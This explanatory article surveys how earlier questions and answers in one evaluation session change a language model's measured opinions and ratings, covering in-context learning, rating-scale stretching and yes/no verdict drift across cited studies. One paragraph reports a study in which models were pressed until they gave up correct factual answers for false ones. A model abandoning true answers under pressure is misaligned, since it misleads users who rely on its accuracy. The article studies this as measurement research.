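# How language models adapt to the task format in repeated evaluations, and what this does to measured stance

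## What happens when a model answers many questions in one session

Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure the opinions, values or personality traits that a language model expresses. Some use tests made for people, such as personality inventories and opinion polls, and others write their own questions. A test may have dozens or hundreds of questions, and researchers must decide whether to ask each one in a new conversation or all of them in the same one. The choice matters because a model's answer depends on all the text in its context, which in a single conversation includes the earlier questions and the model's own answers to them.

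A *trial* is one question and its answer. A *session* is a sequence of trials in which the model sees all the earlier ones. The *history* at any point in a session is the earlier questions and answers.

### What the model receives

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts which text is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that turn an input into a prediction. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same however many questions the model answers. The text in the context window, which the model can refer to while it generates an answer, does change from one request to the next.

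The conversation itself lives outside the network. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, calls the interface stateless: the programmer's software sends the full history every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes requests to the GPT models in the same way. So an evaluator who runs a session of three trials sends three requests, each longer than the last. Suppose the instructions ask for a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the model gives the ratings 4, 2 and 4:

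| Trial | Text in the request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions; "Cities should ban cars from their centres" | 4 |
| 2 | Instructions; the item on cars; the rating 4; "Voting should be compulsory" | 2 |
| 3 | Instructions; the item on cars; the rating 4; the item on voting; the rating 2; "Zoos should close" | 4 |

By the tenth trial, the request includes the nine earlier exchanges, and the tenth answer depends on all of them. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers, so the evaluator's program sends only the new question. This simplifies the program, but each answer still depends on the earlier exchanges. OpenAI, for example, still bills every earlier token as input.

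Anthropic lets programmers write the model's earlier answers by hand, so evaluators can construct whatever history they want. The history can also contain more than the visible ratings. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the newer Claude models keep that reasoning in context by default as the conversation continues, while some older ones drop it when the next question arrives. The same questionnaire can therefore produce different histories for two models from the same company.

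### How one answer comes about

For each next token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the item on zoos, these *token probabilities* might be 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "3" and 0.1 shared among all other tokens. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16 at $T = 0.5$. Near zero, the most likely token is almost always drawn, though Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

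A researcher with access to the token probabilities can get the whole distribution over the five ratings from one request. That access has become rarer. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support it, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that this model ignores the temperature setting as well. With such models, the evaluator has to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

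Each token a model samples is added to the text, so its output becomes part of the input for whatever follows. This allows *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context window and applies it to the next case without any change to its weights. *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time. The model read a series of two-sentence stories in which a pronoun clearly referred either to the subject of the previous sentence or to the other character, followed by stories where the pronoun could mean either. After a run of "other character" stories, the model chose the subject less often, as human participants had done in the original experiment. It did not adapt in the same way when the pattern concerned who gave something and who received it.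 A second model, FLAN-UL2, answered "yes" to every ambiguous question, which left nothing to analyse. Both models are old now, but the study shows that a model can pick up patterns during a session that nobody put in the instructions, and that which patterns it picks up has to be tested.

### Three ways of giving a test

A *fresh context* is a new conversation for each question, containing only the instructions and that question. A running session keeps all the questions and answers in one conversation, with one question asked at a time. *Joint presentation* puts several questions into a single prompt, and the model answers them together. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) call these procedures single-item, sequential and battery in *QSTN*, a paper on a software package for giving questionnaires to models.

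Joint presentation, which puts all the questions in a single request, doesn't remove the effect of history. The model still writes its answers one after another, so the context for the fifth answer includes the first four. Even the first answer's context includes all the later questions, which never happens in a running session, where questions arrive one at a time.

Researchers who want each item to stand alone present it in a fresh context. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires, sending one item per request. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues made an early argument for the practice in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They objected to giving personality tests as a running interview transcript, as other researchers had done, because each response then "is not an independent event" but depends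 on all the previous responses shown in the transcript. They added that the order of the questionnaire probably biases the result. In their own study, they presented each item by itself and picked the rating to which the model gave the highest probability as a continuation, so that no item could affect another.

Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th question, $y_i$ its answer and $c_i$ the session history before that question. If each question is asked in a fresh context, the probability of the whole set of answers is the product of the terms $p(y_i \mid x_i)$. In a single session, it is the product of the terms $p(y_i \mid x_i, c_i)$, where each $c_i$ contains the answers $y_1$ to $y_{i-1}$. Forty answers from one session are therefore not forty independent measurements, and a statistic computed as if they were will misrepresent how much the evaluator knows.

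Cost pulls in various directions. Kreutner and colleagues counted tokens for a 16-question survey on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and timed a full run with 7,530 simulated respondents, three times each:

| Way of giving the test | Requests per respondent | Input tokens per respondent | Time for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running session | 16 | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| Fresh context | 16 | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
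| Joint presentation | 1 | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

The running session uses more input tokens than fresh contexts because it re-sends all earlier exchanges with each new question. Over $n$ questions, it re-sends $n(n-1)/2$ exchanges, which makes 120 for 16 questions, at about 33 tokens each. With 100 questions of the same length, it would re-send 4,950 exchanges and need roughly 190,000 input tokens, compared with 27,000 for fresh contexts.

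Caching removes much of the cost of resending a session's history with each request. The provider stores its processing of text that recurs at the start of successive requests and charges less to read it again. In December 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million new input tokens on Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.20 per million read from the cache. Caching works well for a growing session because each request begins with the previous one. Short items in fresh contexts may not benefit, because the provider does not cache prompts below a minimum length, which is 512 tokens on the newest Claude models. Caching does not change what is in the model's context, which still includes the session's history.

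Other evaluators deliberately keep earlier items and answers in the context. Lam and colleagues gave their model all previous items and its own responses because human participants also judge each new item in light of what they have just read and answered. If the aim is to compare a model with people who filled in a questionnaire from top to bottom, a fresh context for each item matches the human procedure less closely. Presenting all the items together can serve the same purpose, since it roughly resembles a printed questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) presents the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test, as one block of 44 items. That study also varies whether the questionnaire and a later behavioural task share a conversation, so the choice of whether to keep the history arises between tests as well as between items.

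The formats also differ in how closely they resemble real use, since people mostly talk to chatbots over several turns. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had a model answer the last message of 180 real conversations twice, with and without the earlier turns. A second model judged the two answers materially different in 44.7% of cases after weighting (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). This is a good reason not to treat the isolated question as the natural one. It is weaker evidence about opinions, because the earlier turns of a real conversation often contain part of the request, and an answer given without them can miss what the user wanted. Questionnaire items rarely depend on each other in this way.

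The choice between joint presentation and fresh contexts changes the answers. In the study by Kreutner and colleagues, models role-played American survey respondents and rated their feelings towards social groups from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far the distribution of simulated ratings was from the real one within each subgroup of the population. For Llama 3.3 70B, joint presentation brought the simulated distribution about 8% closer to the real one than fresh contexts did. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fresh contexts gave the closest match. Accuracy for individual respondents hardly changed. Because the answers were role-played, their closeness to human data doesn't measure a model's own position, but the differences in distance do show that the procedures produced different distributions of answers.

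### What it means for a stance to change

A single answer is a poor measure of a model's position because the model may answer differently next time. *Stance* here means the distribution of a model's answers to a question over repeated runs. In a fresh context, this distribution is $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each answer $y$ to question $x$. After a history $c$, it is $p(y \mid x, c)$.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, use nearly the same notation for a related problem. They compare the principle a model endorses in general with the one it follows in a concrete scenario, and offer two measures of the gap. Carried over to sessions, the simpler one is the absolute difference in the probability of one answer:

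$$D = |p(y \mid x, c) - p(y \mid x)|$$

If a model agrees with a statement in 80% of fresh runs and in 50% of runs after some history, $D$ is 0.3. The other measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each answer's probability after the history by the logarithm of that probability divided by the answer's probability in fresh runs, then sums the results over all answers. In this example it is about 0.22 (with natural logarithms). This measure is awkward for questionnaires because the estimate is infinite if an answer never occurs in the fresh runs but occurs even once after the history. This happens often with models that give the same rating nearly every time.

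Gu and colleagues also advise a "cold start" (a new chat) for every prompt in a chat interface because, they say, a model that has stated a preference tends to stay consistent with it later in the chat.

Comparing distributions of answers, rather than single answers, helps avoid mistaking chance variation for an effect of the conversation history. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model and found that a fair number got different kinds of answer in different places, more often when the conversation stuck to one topic. The history is a likely cause, since the wording was the same, but two single answers can also differ by chance, and only repeated runs with the same history show how often that happens.

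If the two distributions do differ, the model may be expressing a different position only because of this context, or something may have changed that would also affect its answers in a new conversation. People who change their minds in an interview usually keep the new opinion afterwards, but a language model with fixed weights and no stored memory cannot carry one into a new conversation. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) formally describes this as the baseline its memory system is meant to improve on: the system uses the internal state computed from the input for the current turn, then discards it, so no information persists across sessions. In such a system, every change within a session depends on the context, however large it is and however sincerely the model seems to explain it.

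*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) pressed models on factual questions until they gave up correct answers for false ones, then asked again with different amounts of conversation history. One model got 16 of 46 cases right with the full conversation in view and 41 in a fresh context. Two other models barely differed, with 30 correct out of 34 under full history against 32 in a fresh context, and 27 out of 31 against 29. The first model's collapse was therefore real within that conversation, but most of it disappeared after a reset. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) builds this comparison into 200 interview sessions that use the same questions in the same order. Half the sessions run continuously, and half start a new conversation before every question. Dividing the average score under reset by the average under full history shows how much of the effect depends on the history.

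Evaluators who rely on the condition "no stored memory" should first check that it holds. Many chat products write notes about a conversation and insert them at the start of the next one, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains, so a new chat window is not always a fresh context. The notes add text to the context window but don't change the model's weights, so deleting them completes the reset. The same lesson describes compaction, in which the software replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary. In a very long session, the model's context may therefore differ from the conversation in the log.

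*Carryover* is any difference between $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid x, c)$, whatever in the history produced it. In the three-trial session above, it could have several causes. The model may have learned from the first two answers to reply with a bare digit and to use the middle of the scale. It may be keeping its answers consistent with its earlier verdicts, or balancing them. The items may have revealed which test this is, and therefore which answers usually go with it. The order may matter, so that the item on zoos would have received a different answer if it had come first. Or the content of the earlier exchanges may bear on the question, as an argument or a piece of information would. This last cause is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a change of position.

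## How earlier trials teach the answer format and the use of the rating scale

The earlier answers in a session also serve as examples of the answer format. A model can learn from them that "it depends" is not an option, or that ratings have so far stayed between 2 and 4. *Format adaptation* is a change in later answers caused by learning such patterns, regardless of what the questions are about. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on classification rather than opinion, in which researchers gave models solved examples and altered the solutions.

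### What examples teach when their answers are random

A *demonstration* is a solved example placed before the real question. A model might read several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review with no label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels had to be correct by replacing them with random picks from the allowed set, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative". They ran six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations, and used two methods of reading off each model's predictions. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones (2.6 on average in classification, 1.7 in multiple choice), and the models still did better than with no demonstrations.

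Most of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than correct answers. Min and colleagues changed other features one at a time. When they replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, most set-ups lost 3 to 16 points. When they used random English words as labels, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations with random words as labels still worked better than demonstrations with no labels, so the pattern of a text followed by a short answer also helped. Four demonstrations were enough for a clear gain, and going beyond eight added little. If evaluation sessions work the same way, a model learns most of the format in the first few trials, and an evaluator who compares the twentieth trial with the fortieth will miss this early learning.

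Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that this work had run together. *Task recognition* means working out which familiar task this is, and then doing it as the model would have done it anyway. The texts and the labels matter for this, but it makes no difference which label goes with which text. With example texts $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and a new text $x$:

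$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

*Task learning* means picking up a new rule from the pairs. To measure the two abilities, Pan and colleagues varied the labels on 16 classification datasets, using models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label on a glowing review | What the model can use |
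|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| Random picks from the real labels | "positive" or "negative" | Recognition only |
| Arbitrary symbols, used consistently, with no description of the task | "1", as on every favourable review | Learning only |

With random labels, scores hardly depended on the size of the model or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance after eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steeply with more demonstrations. After 16 demonstrations, the largest OPT and GPT-3 models did as well as with correct labels in plain English.

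This changed how the 2022 result is interpreted. Random labels reduce accuracy only slightly in small models with few examples, but the loss grows with model size and the number of examples, because large models do learn from the pairs. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the context, although these labels do not easily override preferences acquired in training. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds some evidence from inside the networks. It traced task recognition and task learning to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Disabling the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, whereas disabling the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy.

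In a session of policy questions, the questions and the permitted answers are enough for a model to recognize the task. A large model could also extract a rule from how policies are paired with verdicts, such as agreeing with whatever lowers taxes. If the 2022 result had held for all models, evaluators could have treated the particular verdicts in a history as nearly irrelevant. Unlike in these experiments, the model in a session writes the example answers itself, so if its first answer is a paragraph of qualifications, that is the only example it has when it writes the second.

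Liu (2026) concludes in *In-Context Fixation* that a model treats the labels it has seen as the complete list of possible answers. Liu gave models eight short descriptions of animals, each labelled with a nonsense word ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb"), followed by a description of a dog. Four small models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

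In Liu's results, leaving an answer out of the examples made it less likely but did not rule it out. In a version with four real animal names, the models gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.2% when they saw no examples, so "dog" had almost no probability to lose. When the examples used "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", the models still gave "dog" between 3.5% and 41%, compared with 33% to 82% when the examples included it. On a rating scale, a 5 might similarly become rarer after ten ratings between 2 and 4, but Liu tested words, not ratings.

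Another of Liu's experiments shows that earlier examples can set the form of an answer separately from its direction. When the example labels were "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that an answer began with "very" rose from below 0.1% to between 74% and 98%. The next word depended on the mix of positive and negative labels in the examples. These were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. In one instruction-trained model, putting the examples in the usual chat layout greatly weakened a related effect, so the figures are probably too high for chat models in ordinary sessions.

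### How answerability moves a score

In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied why demonstrations improve the scores of models that do have such training. They sorted the answers on nine classification datasets by whether a scoring program could count them. The program could not count answers outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" when the choices were "positive" and "negative", or answers with an acceptable meaning in a form it did not recognise, such as "none-entailment" for "not entailment". With five demonstrations in the prompt, almost all of these answers became countable, which accounted for a large part of the improvement in scores. Among the answers that were already countable, the demonstrations corrected about as many as they made wrong. Using incorrect labels in the demonstrations barely reduced their effect on whether answers could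 be counted.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about worked examples in reasoning tasks. In strong models, the examples mainly aligned the output format, and the models usually did at least as well without them.

In a test with correct answers, an answer that becomes countable can only help the score or leave it where it was. A measure of stance is different, because the newly countable answers can pull the result either way. Here is an invented example. An evaluator puts 100 prompts to a model and asks whether it agrees or disagrees with each. In fresh contexts the model answers 60 of them and declines the rest, and it agrees with 36 of the 60. In a session, where the history consists of plain one-word answers, it answers 90. The original 60 answers are all the same as before. Of the 30 prompts that it used to decline, it agrees with 9:

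| | Fresh contexts | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 36 | 45 |
| Disagrees | 24 | 45 |
| Declines | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement among answered prompts | 60% | 50% |

The score has fallen by 10 points although no earlier answer changed. In general, it moves by the share of answers that are new, multiplied by the difference in agreement between the new answers and the old ones. Here that is

$$\frac{30}{90} \times (30\% - 60\%) = -10 \text{ points}$$

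If the model had agreed with 27 of the 30 new prompts, the score would have risen by 10 points instead. Whether the score rises or falls depends entirely on which prompts the model used to decline, and these are unlikely to be random. Long and colleagues, for instance, left Llama 2 out of their hate-speech tasks because of its safety mechanism. In opinion research, the declined prompts are likely to be the most contested ones.

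Two simple calculations would have kept the evaluator from misreading the totals. The first is the agreement rate on the 60 prompts answered in both conditions, which is 60% both times. The second is the range of possible scores, from the case where none of the declined prompts would have produced agreement to the case where all of them would. This range is 36% to 76% for the fresh contexts, where the model declined 40 prompts, and 45% to 55% for the session. The second range lies inside the first, so the totals are not evidence that the model's view of any policy changed.

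The model's behavior still changed, since it declined to answer on 40% of disputes before and 10% after. If declining counts as an answer, that is a large change in stance, and for some purposes it is the main finding. But it would be a mistake to report it as a fall in agreement. Earlier trials should also be able to make declining more common, because a session that opens with several refusals gives the model examples of refusing.

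Answers that a program cannot read cause the same problem as refusals, and their rate can differ between conditions, as it does in the yes/no experiments on earlier verdicts. Answers that a program misreads are worse. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel, and their program took the last number in each reply as the rating. The model grok-4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the program recorded a number from the explanation. This affected 25 of 2,400 ratings and reversed the sign of some of them. Marks and Vollberg found the errors by checking the stored replies. Such replies would presumably be rarer in a session full of bare numbers, and an evaluator who had not checked could mistake the resulting difference in ratings for a change in the model's feelings.

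Spelling out the answer format in the instructions can avoid much of this, because the model then has less to learn about the format from earlier trials. Long and colleagues found that an instruction listing the permitted labels worked about as well as demonstrations, and that adding demonstrations to such an instruction brought almost no further benefit.

### How ratings change when earlier ratings are in view

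Instructions can require a whole number from −50 to 50, but it is much harder to define in them what a 30 means. Marks and Vollberg specified the exact answer format and the meaning of both ends of the scale, but their models' ratings still changed once the models could see earlier ratings.

In their first study, a model reads that it is about to pick one of two shapes and will win a stated sum if it picks the right one. It then rates how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Other trials use a loss. There are twenty amounts from £0.20 to £12, which makes 40 outcomes. Marks and Vollberg collected the ratings in three ways:

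- *Alone*: every outcome has a fresh context.
- *With memory*: every prompt opens with a log of all the earlier questions and the model's answers to them. The log sits inside a single message instead of forming separate turns of a conversation, but it contains what a running session would contain. In this study it also included gambles that the model had chosen or turned down.
- *Jointly*: all 40 outcomes appear as a numbered list in one prompt, and the model returns a list of ratings.

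Ten models rated outcomes alone. Only two of them, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and Moonshot AI's kimi-k2.5, also ran with memory and jointly, so everything the study has to say about history rests on these two. For each model and condition there were 30 simulated participants, which are independent runs of the same model with the outcomes in different orders. (The tenth model, a base version of Llama 3.1, had 60 runs from an earlier round with slightly different wording.)

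Marks and Vollberg summarised the ratings with a power function:

$$\text{rating} = \beta \times \text{amount}^{\rho}$$

They fitted it separately to gains and losses, with a minus sign for losses. The number β is the size of the rating at £1, and the exponent ρ describes the curve. At ρ = 1 the ratings form a straight line, and doubling the amount doubles the rating. At ρ = 0.2, doubling the amount raises the rating by only 15%. The table gives the results, with the ratings for wins calculated from the fitted values:

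| Model and condition | ρ for gains | ρ for losses | Rating of a £1 win | Rating of a £12 win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2.5, alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18 | 30 |
| kimi-k2.5, with memory | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11 | 44 |
| kimi-k2.5, jointly | 0.96 | 0.87 | 5 | 50 |
| gpt-5-nano, alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | 27 | 40 |
| gpt-5-nano, with memory | 0.34 | 0.45 | 21 | 48 |
| gpt-5-nano, jointly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 | 18 |

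The exponent ρ rises from about 0.16–0.20 when wins are rated alone to 0.34–0.56 when the model has memory of earlier trials, and to 0.87–0.98 when wins are rated jointly. A model rates a £12 win about 1.6 times as high as a £1 win at ρ = 0.2, about 3.1 times as high at 0.45, and about 11.4 times as high at 0.98. For kimi-k2.5, the rating of a £1 win falls by three-quarters between the first condition and the last, while the rating of a £12 win rises. A researcher who took either rating as the model's attitude to winning money would report a large change, downward for £1 and upward for £12.

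The second study replaced the shapes with shares in a trading app, and the shares had gone up or down by 0.2% to 12%. This time the log contained only ratings. The exponents were 0.26–0.43 alone, 0.52–0.68 with memory and 0.98–0.99 jointly. The order of the conditions was therefore the same in both models and both studies.

Marks and Vollberg propose that a model rating one outcome alone can rely only on general associations between amounts and feelings that it learned in training. When its context includes other amounts, it can space its ratings relative to one another. They connect this to an old finding that people judge an item partly by its place within the range of items they are shown.

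In gpt-5-nano, however, the joint result has a simpler explanation. In 25 of its 30 joint runs, the model returned the amount as the rating, rounded to a whole number (12 for winning £12, −12 for losing it). It did the same in 13 of 30 runs with the shares. Marks and Vollberg treat these as legitimate ratings, and they may be, but copying a number produces a straight line without requiring any comparison with the other items. The exponent of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence of whether gpt-5-nano was comparing outcomes. The joint prompt in the first study also told the models to treat each trial as a separate, independent scenario, but the ratings still did not resemble those given to items presented alone.

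The memory condition is better evidence because the model gives one number at a time, as it does when it rates outcomes alone. But the prompts are much longer, and neither study tested a log containing ratings of unrelated things, so it is unclear whether the model needs to see comparable amounts or whether a column of varied numbers would have the same effect. The scale also has a fixed top and bottom, which flattens the curve for any model whose ratings start high. Marks and Vollberg list a wider or unlimited scale as a check they have not made.

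The runs also differed more from one another with memory. Marks and Vollberg fitted several shapes of curve to every run and picked the best. When kimi-k2.5 rated outcomes without memory, the same shape fit best in 28 of 30 runs. With memory, the most common shape fit best in only 15, another seven runs rose and then levelled off, and the rest were divided among three other shapes, including one straight line. This made the average less certain. The 95% interval for the difference between gains and losses at £1 was about eight times as wide with memory as without for kimi-k2.5, and about six times as wide for gpt-5-nano. Each run had half as many ratings with memory, but that alone should widen an interval by a factor of only about 1.4.

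A likely reason is that the first few ratings in a session become the reference points for the rest. Suppose the model starts one run by rating a £10 win 40, and starts another by rating a £0.40 win 40. In the first run it has plenty of room below 40 for smaller wins, but in the second it has to fit nearly every later win into the top ten points of the scale or contradict its earlier rating. Marks and Vollberg did not test this directly, but each run had its own order, so it could have happened. If this explanation is right, a longer session does not average out the problem, because even forty ratings from one session share a scale that depends on which items happened to come first. Only further sessions can show how much that scale varies.

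Showing models more than one question changed how they used the scale, and this also affected whether they rated gains more intensely than losses. When models rated each outcome alone, eight of the nine instruction-trained ones rated a £1 gain more intensely than a £1 loss, the reverse of the usual pattern in human choices. Marks and Vollberg named this "silicon gain amplification". Kimi-k2.5 rated the gain 3.1 points higher in this condition, showed no clear gap with memory, and rated the loss 1.4 points higher in joint ratings. In gpt-5-nano, the gap in favour of gains remained with memory, at 4.6 points, and disappeared only in joint ratings. With the shares, both models had a gap of about 7 points alone and no clear gap in the other two conditions.

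The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts, and a stretched rating scale cannot explain changes in these choices because they involve no scale. Without memory, kimi-k2.5 took 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the sure amount and 10% of those that were worth less. With memory, it took 74% and 26%. In the trials with shares, where the log held only ratings, the proportion of good gambles it took still fell from 99.9% to 91.7%. The choices of gpt-5-nano barely changed. Something in the history made kimi-k2.5's choices less consistent, and learning to use the numbers from −50 to 50 cannot be the whole explanation.

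### Several ratings of the same thing

Evaluators often want many ratings of a single object, such as a politician's honesty, competence and warmth. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of requesting such ratings together. They had four OpenAI models score one description of a business venture from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, including its team, its finances and its market. They requested the scores either in a separate prompt for each criterion or all in one prompt, and repeated each condition 30 times.

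The two ways of asking gave significantly different scores (p < 0.05) in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and criterion, compared with about two expected by chance. Camuffo and colleagues measured the differences with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distances ranged from 0.17 to 15.33 points, with a median of about 3.5. The largest was for GPT-4o's scores on summary structure.

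This shows that the effect exists, but a single description cannot show how large it usually is. The comparison also differs from Marks and Vollberg's, whose joint condition put many outcomes side by side. Here there was only one venture, and the model could take into account its own scores on the other criteria. Position also matters, since some scores changed when Camuffo and colleagues reordered the criteria within the joint prompt.

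Ratings from the same prompt can share an overall impression. Research on human graders calls this the *halo* effect, where an essay that reads well also gets higher marks for its argument and evidence than they deserve. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 models as graders of school essays and found this effect in scores from a single request. Asking for each score in a separate request halved the effect. The audit found no credible sign that the models were worse in this respect than trained human graders. In a questionnaire, the effect would make a model's attitudes look more coherent than they are. For example, a model's answers to ten items on trust in government might agree mainly because it gave them all together.

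### Are ratings given alone or together closer to the truth?

One argument for asking each item alone is that no item can then affect another, as Serapio-García and colleagues pointed out about personality tests. Two research groups with different questionnaires can therefore compare their results for the items they share. Results also vary less between runs, at least in Marks and Vollberg's data. When a model rates items together, its ratings can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the items. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model scores proposals about where the first mistake lies in each of several solutions. When the model scored a batch at once, a proposal that put the first mistake at the same place in every solution could get a spuriously high score, wherever the mistakes really were, because the repetition alone made it look probable.

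However, agreement between runs counts for little if the ratings carry little information. When GPT-4o-mini rated wins alone, its exponent was 0.03, and the fitted curve gives a win of 20 pence about 46 points out of 50. These ratings are highly reproducible but hardly distinguish 20 pence from £12. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same bunching when models rated chatbot responses one at a time, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Ratings crowded near the top and ties were common, so they often failed to separate a better response from a worse one. They were not especially stable either, as at least one in five differed from the model's most frequent rating of the same response.

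One argument for presenting items together is that they show the model what range the scale has to cover. A scale from −50 to 50 has no natural unit, and a model that sees only one item can't know whether the evaluator will later ask about £12 or £12 million. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* had trouble with batches, but it cites several studies in which models judged more reliably when they saw several cases at once. Marks and Vollberg cite similar research on people, which found that a quality that is hard to judge alone becomes usable when there is something to compare it with. Real decisions also usually involve comparison, so ratings given with the alternatives in view may show more about what a model would choose.

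Marks and Vollberg think there is no neutral answer to whether ratings should be collected separately or together, and it is hard to see what evidence could provide one. The model may have no true rating of a £1 win for one procedure to reveal and the other to distort. Camuffo and colleagues recommend asking for ratings separately if they are supposed to be independent. If the ratings are supposed to depend on one another, they recommend telling the model so and asking for them together.

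The choice between fresh contexts and a joint prompt matters less for the order and sign of ratings than for their size. A power function with any positive exponent keeps amounts in the same order, so a £12 win gets a higher rating than a £1 win in every condition. Wins also stay positive and losses negative. If opinion ratings stretch in the same way, an evaluator can use either procedure to find which policies a model prefers and whether it is for or against each of them, though asking about them together will separate them more clearly. But the stretching distorts average ratings, the sizes of gaps, and comparisons between a positive item and a negative one. The same model with the same preferences could give an average support of 72 out of 100 in fresh contexts and 58 in a joint prompt.

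In a running session, the model gives its first rating with no earlier ratings in context and its fortieth with thirty-nine, so its use of the scale may still be shifting while the evaluator collects the data. Even the order of preference is then less reliable, because two items can receive different ratings only because one came early and the other late.

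## How earlier verdicts affect the next verdict

Earlier answers can affect the next one even when the questions are yes/no and there is no rating scale to adjust. After rejecting ten items, a model might reject the eleventh more readily. Psychologists call this *assimilation*, a move toward earlier judgments. The model might instead become more lenient, perhaps because the eleventh item looks good beside the other ten. Psychologists call this *contrast*, a move away from earlier judgments. In a session of opinion questions, assimilation would make a model's positions look more one-sided than they are in fresh contexts, and contrast would make them look more balanced.

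In the largest experiment on this question, a history of earlier verdicts changed the usual verdict in about 15% of cases. The direction of the change described in the paper's text does not match its data.

### The AMEL experiment

In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) asked twelve models for yes/no judgments on whether a piece of code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. Each question had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The models judged the items in a fresh context and after histories of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges. The answers in these histories were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Each combination ran ten times, for a total of 84,088 answers.

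The models were GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI; Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro from Google; DeepSeek V4 Flash; and four models that Temkit ran locally, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 30B. The Gemini models completed only part of the programme. Newer models have since succeeded the models tested.

Temkit, not the models, assembled these histories from clear cases and gave each case its correct answer, so a mostly-"no" history in code review consists mainly of bad code followed by rejections.

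The experiment measures the effect of a history with a bias score:

$$\text{bias score} = P(r \mid \text{history}) - P(r \mid \text{fresh context})$$

$r$ is "yes" for mostly-"yes" histories and "no" for the other two kinds. If a model outputs "no" in 6 of 10 fresh runs and in 8 of 10 runs after a mostly-"no" history, the score is +0.2.

Temkit also compared the most common answer in each set of ten runs with the fresh-context answer. The two differed in 1,280 of 8,387 cells (15.3%), where a cell is one item given to one model after one kind and length of history. The rate was 29% for code review, 11% for forum comments and 6% for meals. Some of these differences must be due to chance, but Temkit did not measure how many by comparing two sets of fresh runs. The share is probably small, since repeated fresh runs gave the same answer about 97% of the time.

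Items that got varying answers in fresh contexts changed more. The average score was −0.135 for the most variable items and −0.041 for items that always got the same answer. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between variability and the size of the change, but part of that correlation would appear even if nothing had changed. If a model says "yes" to an item half the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by chance by about 18 percentage points on average, whereas an item that always gets "no" will show no difference. The average scores are better evidence because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out.

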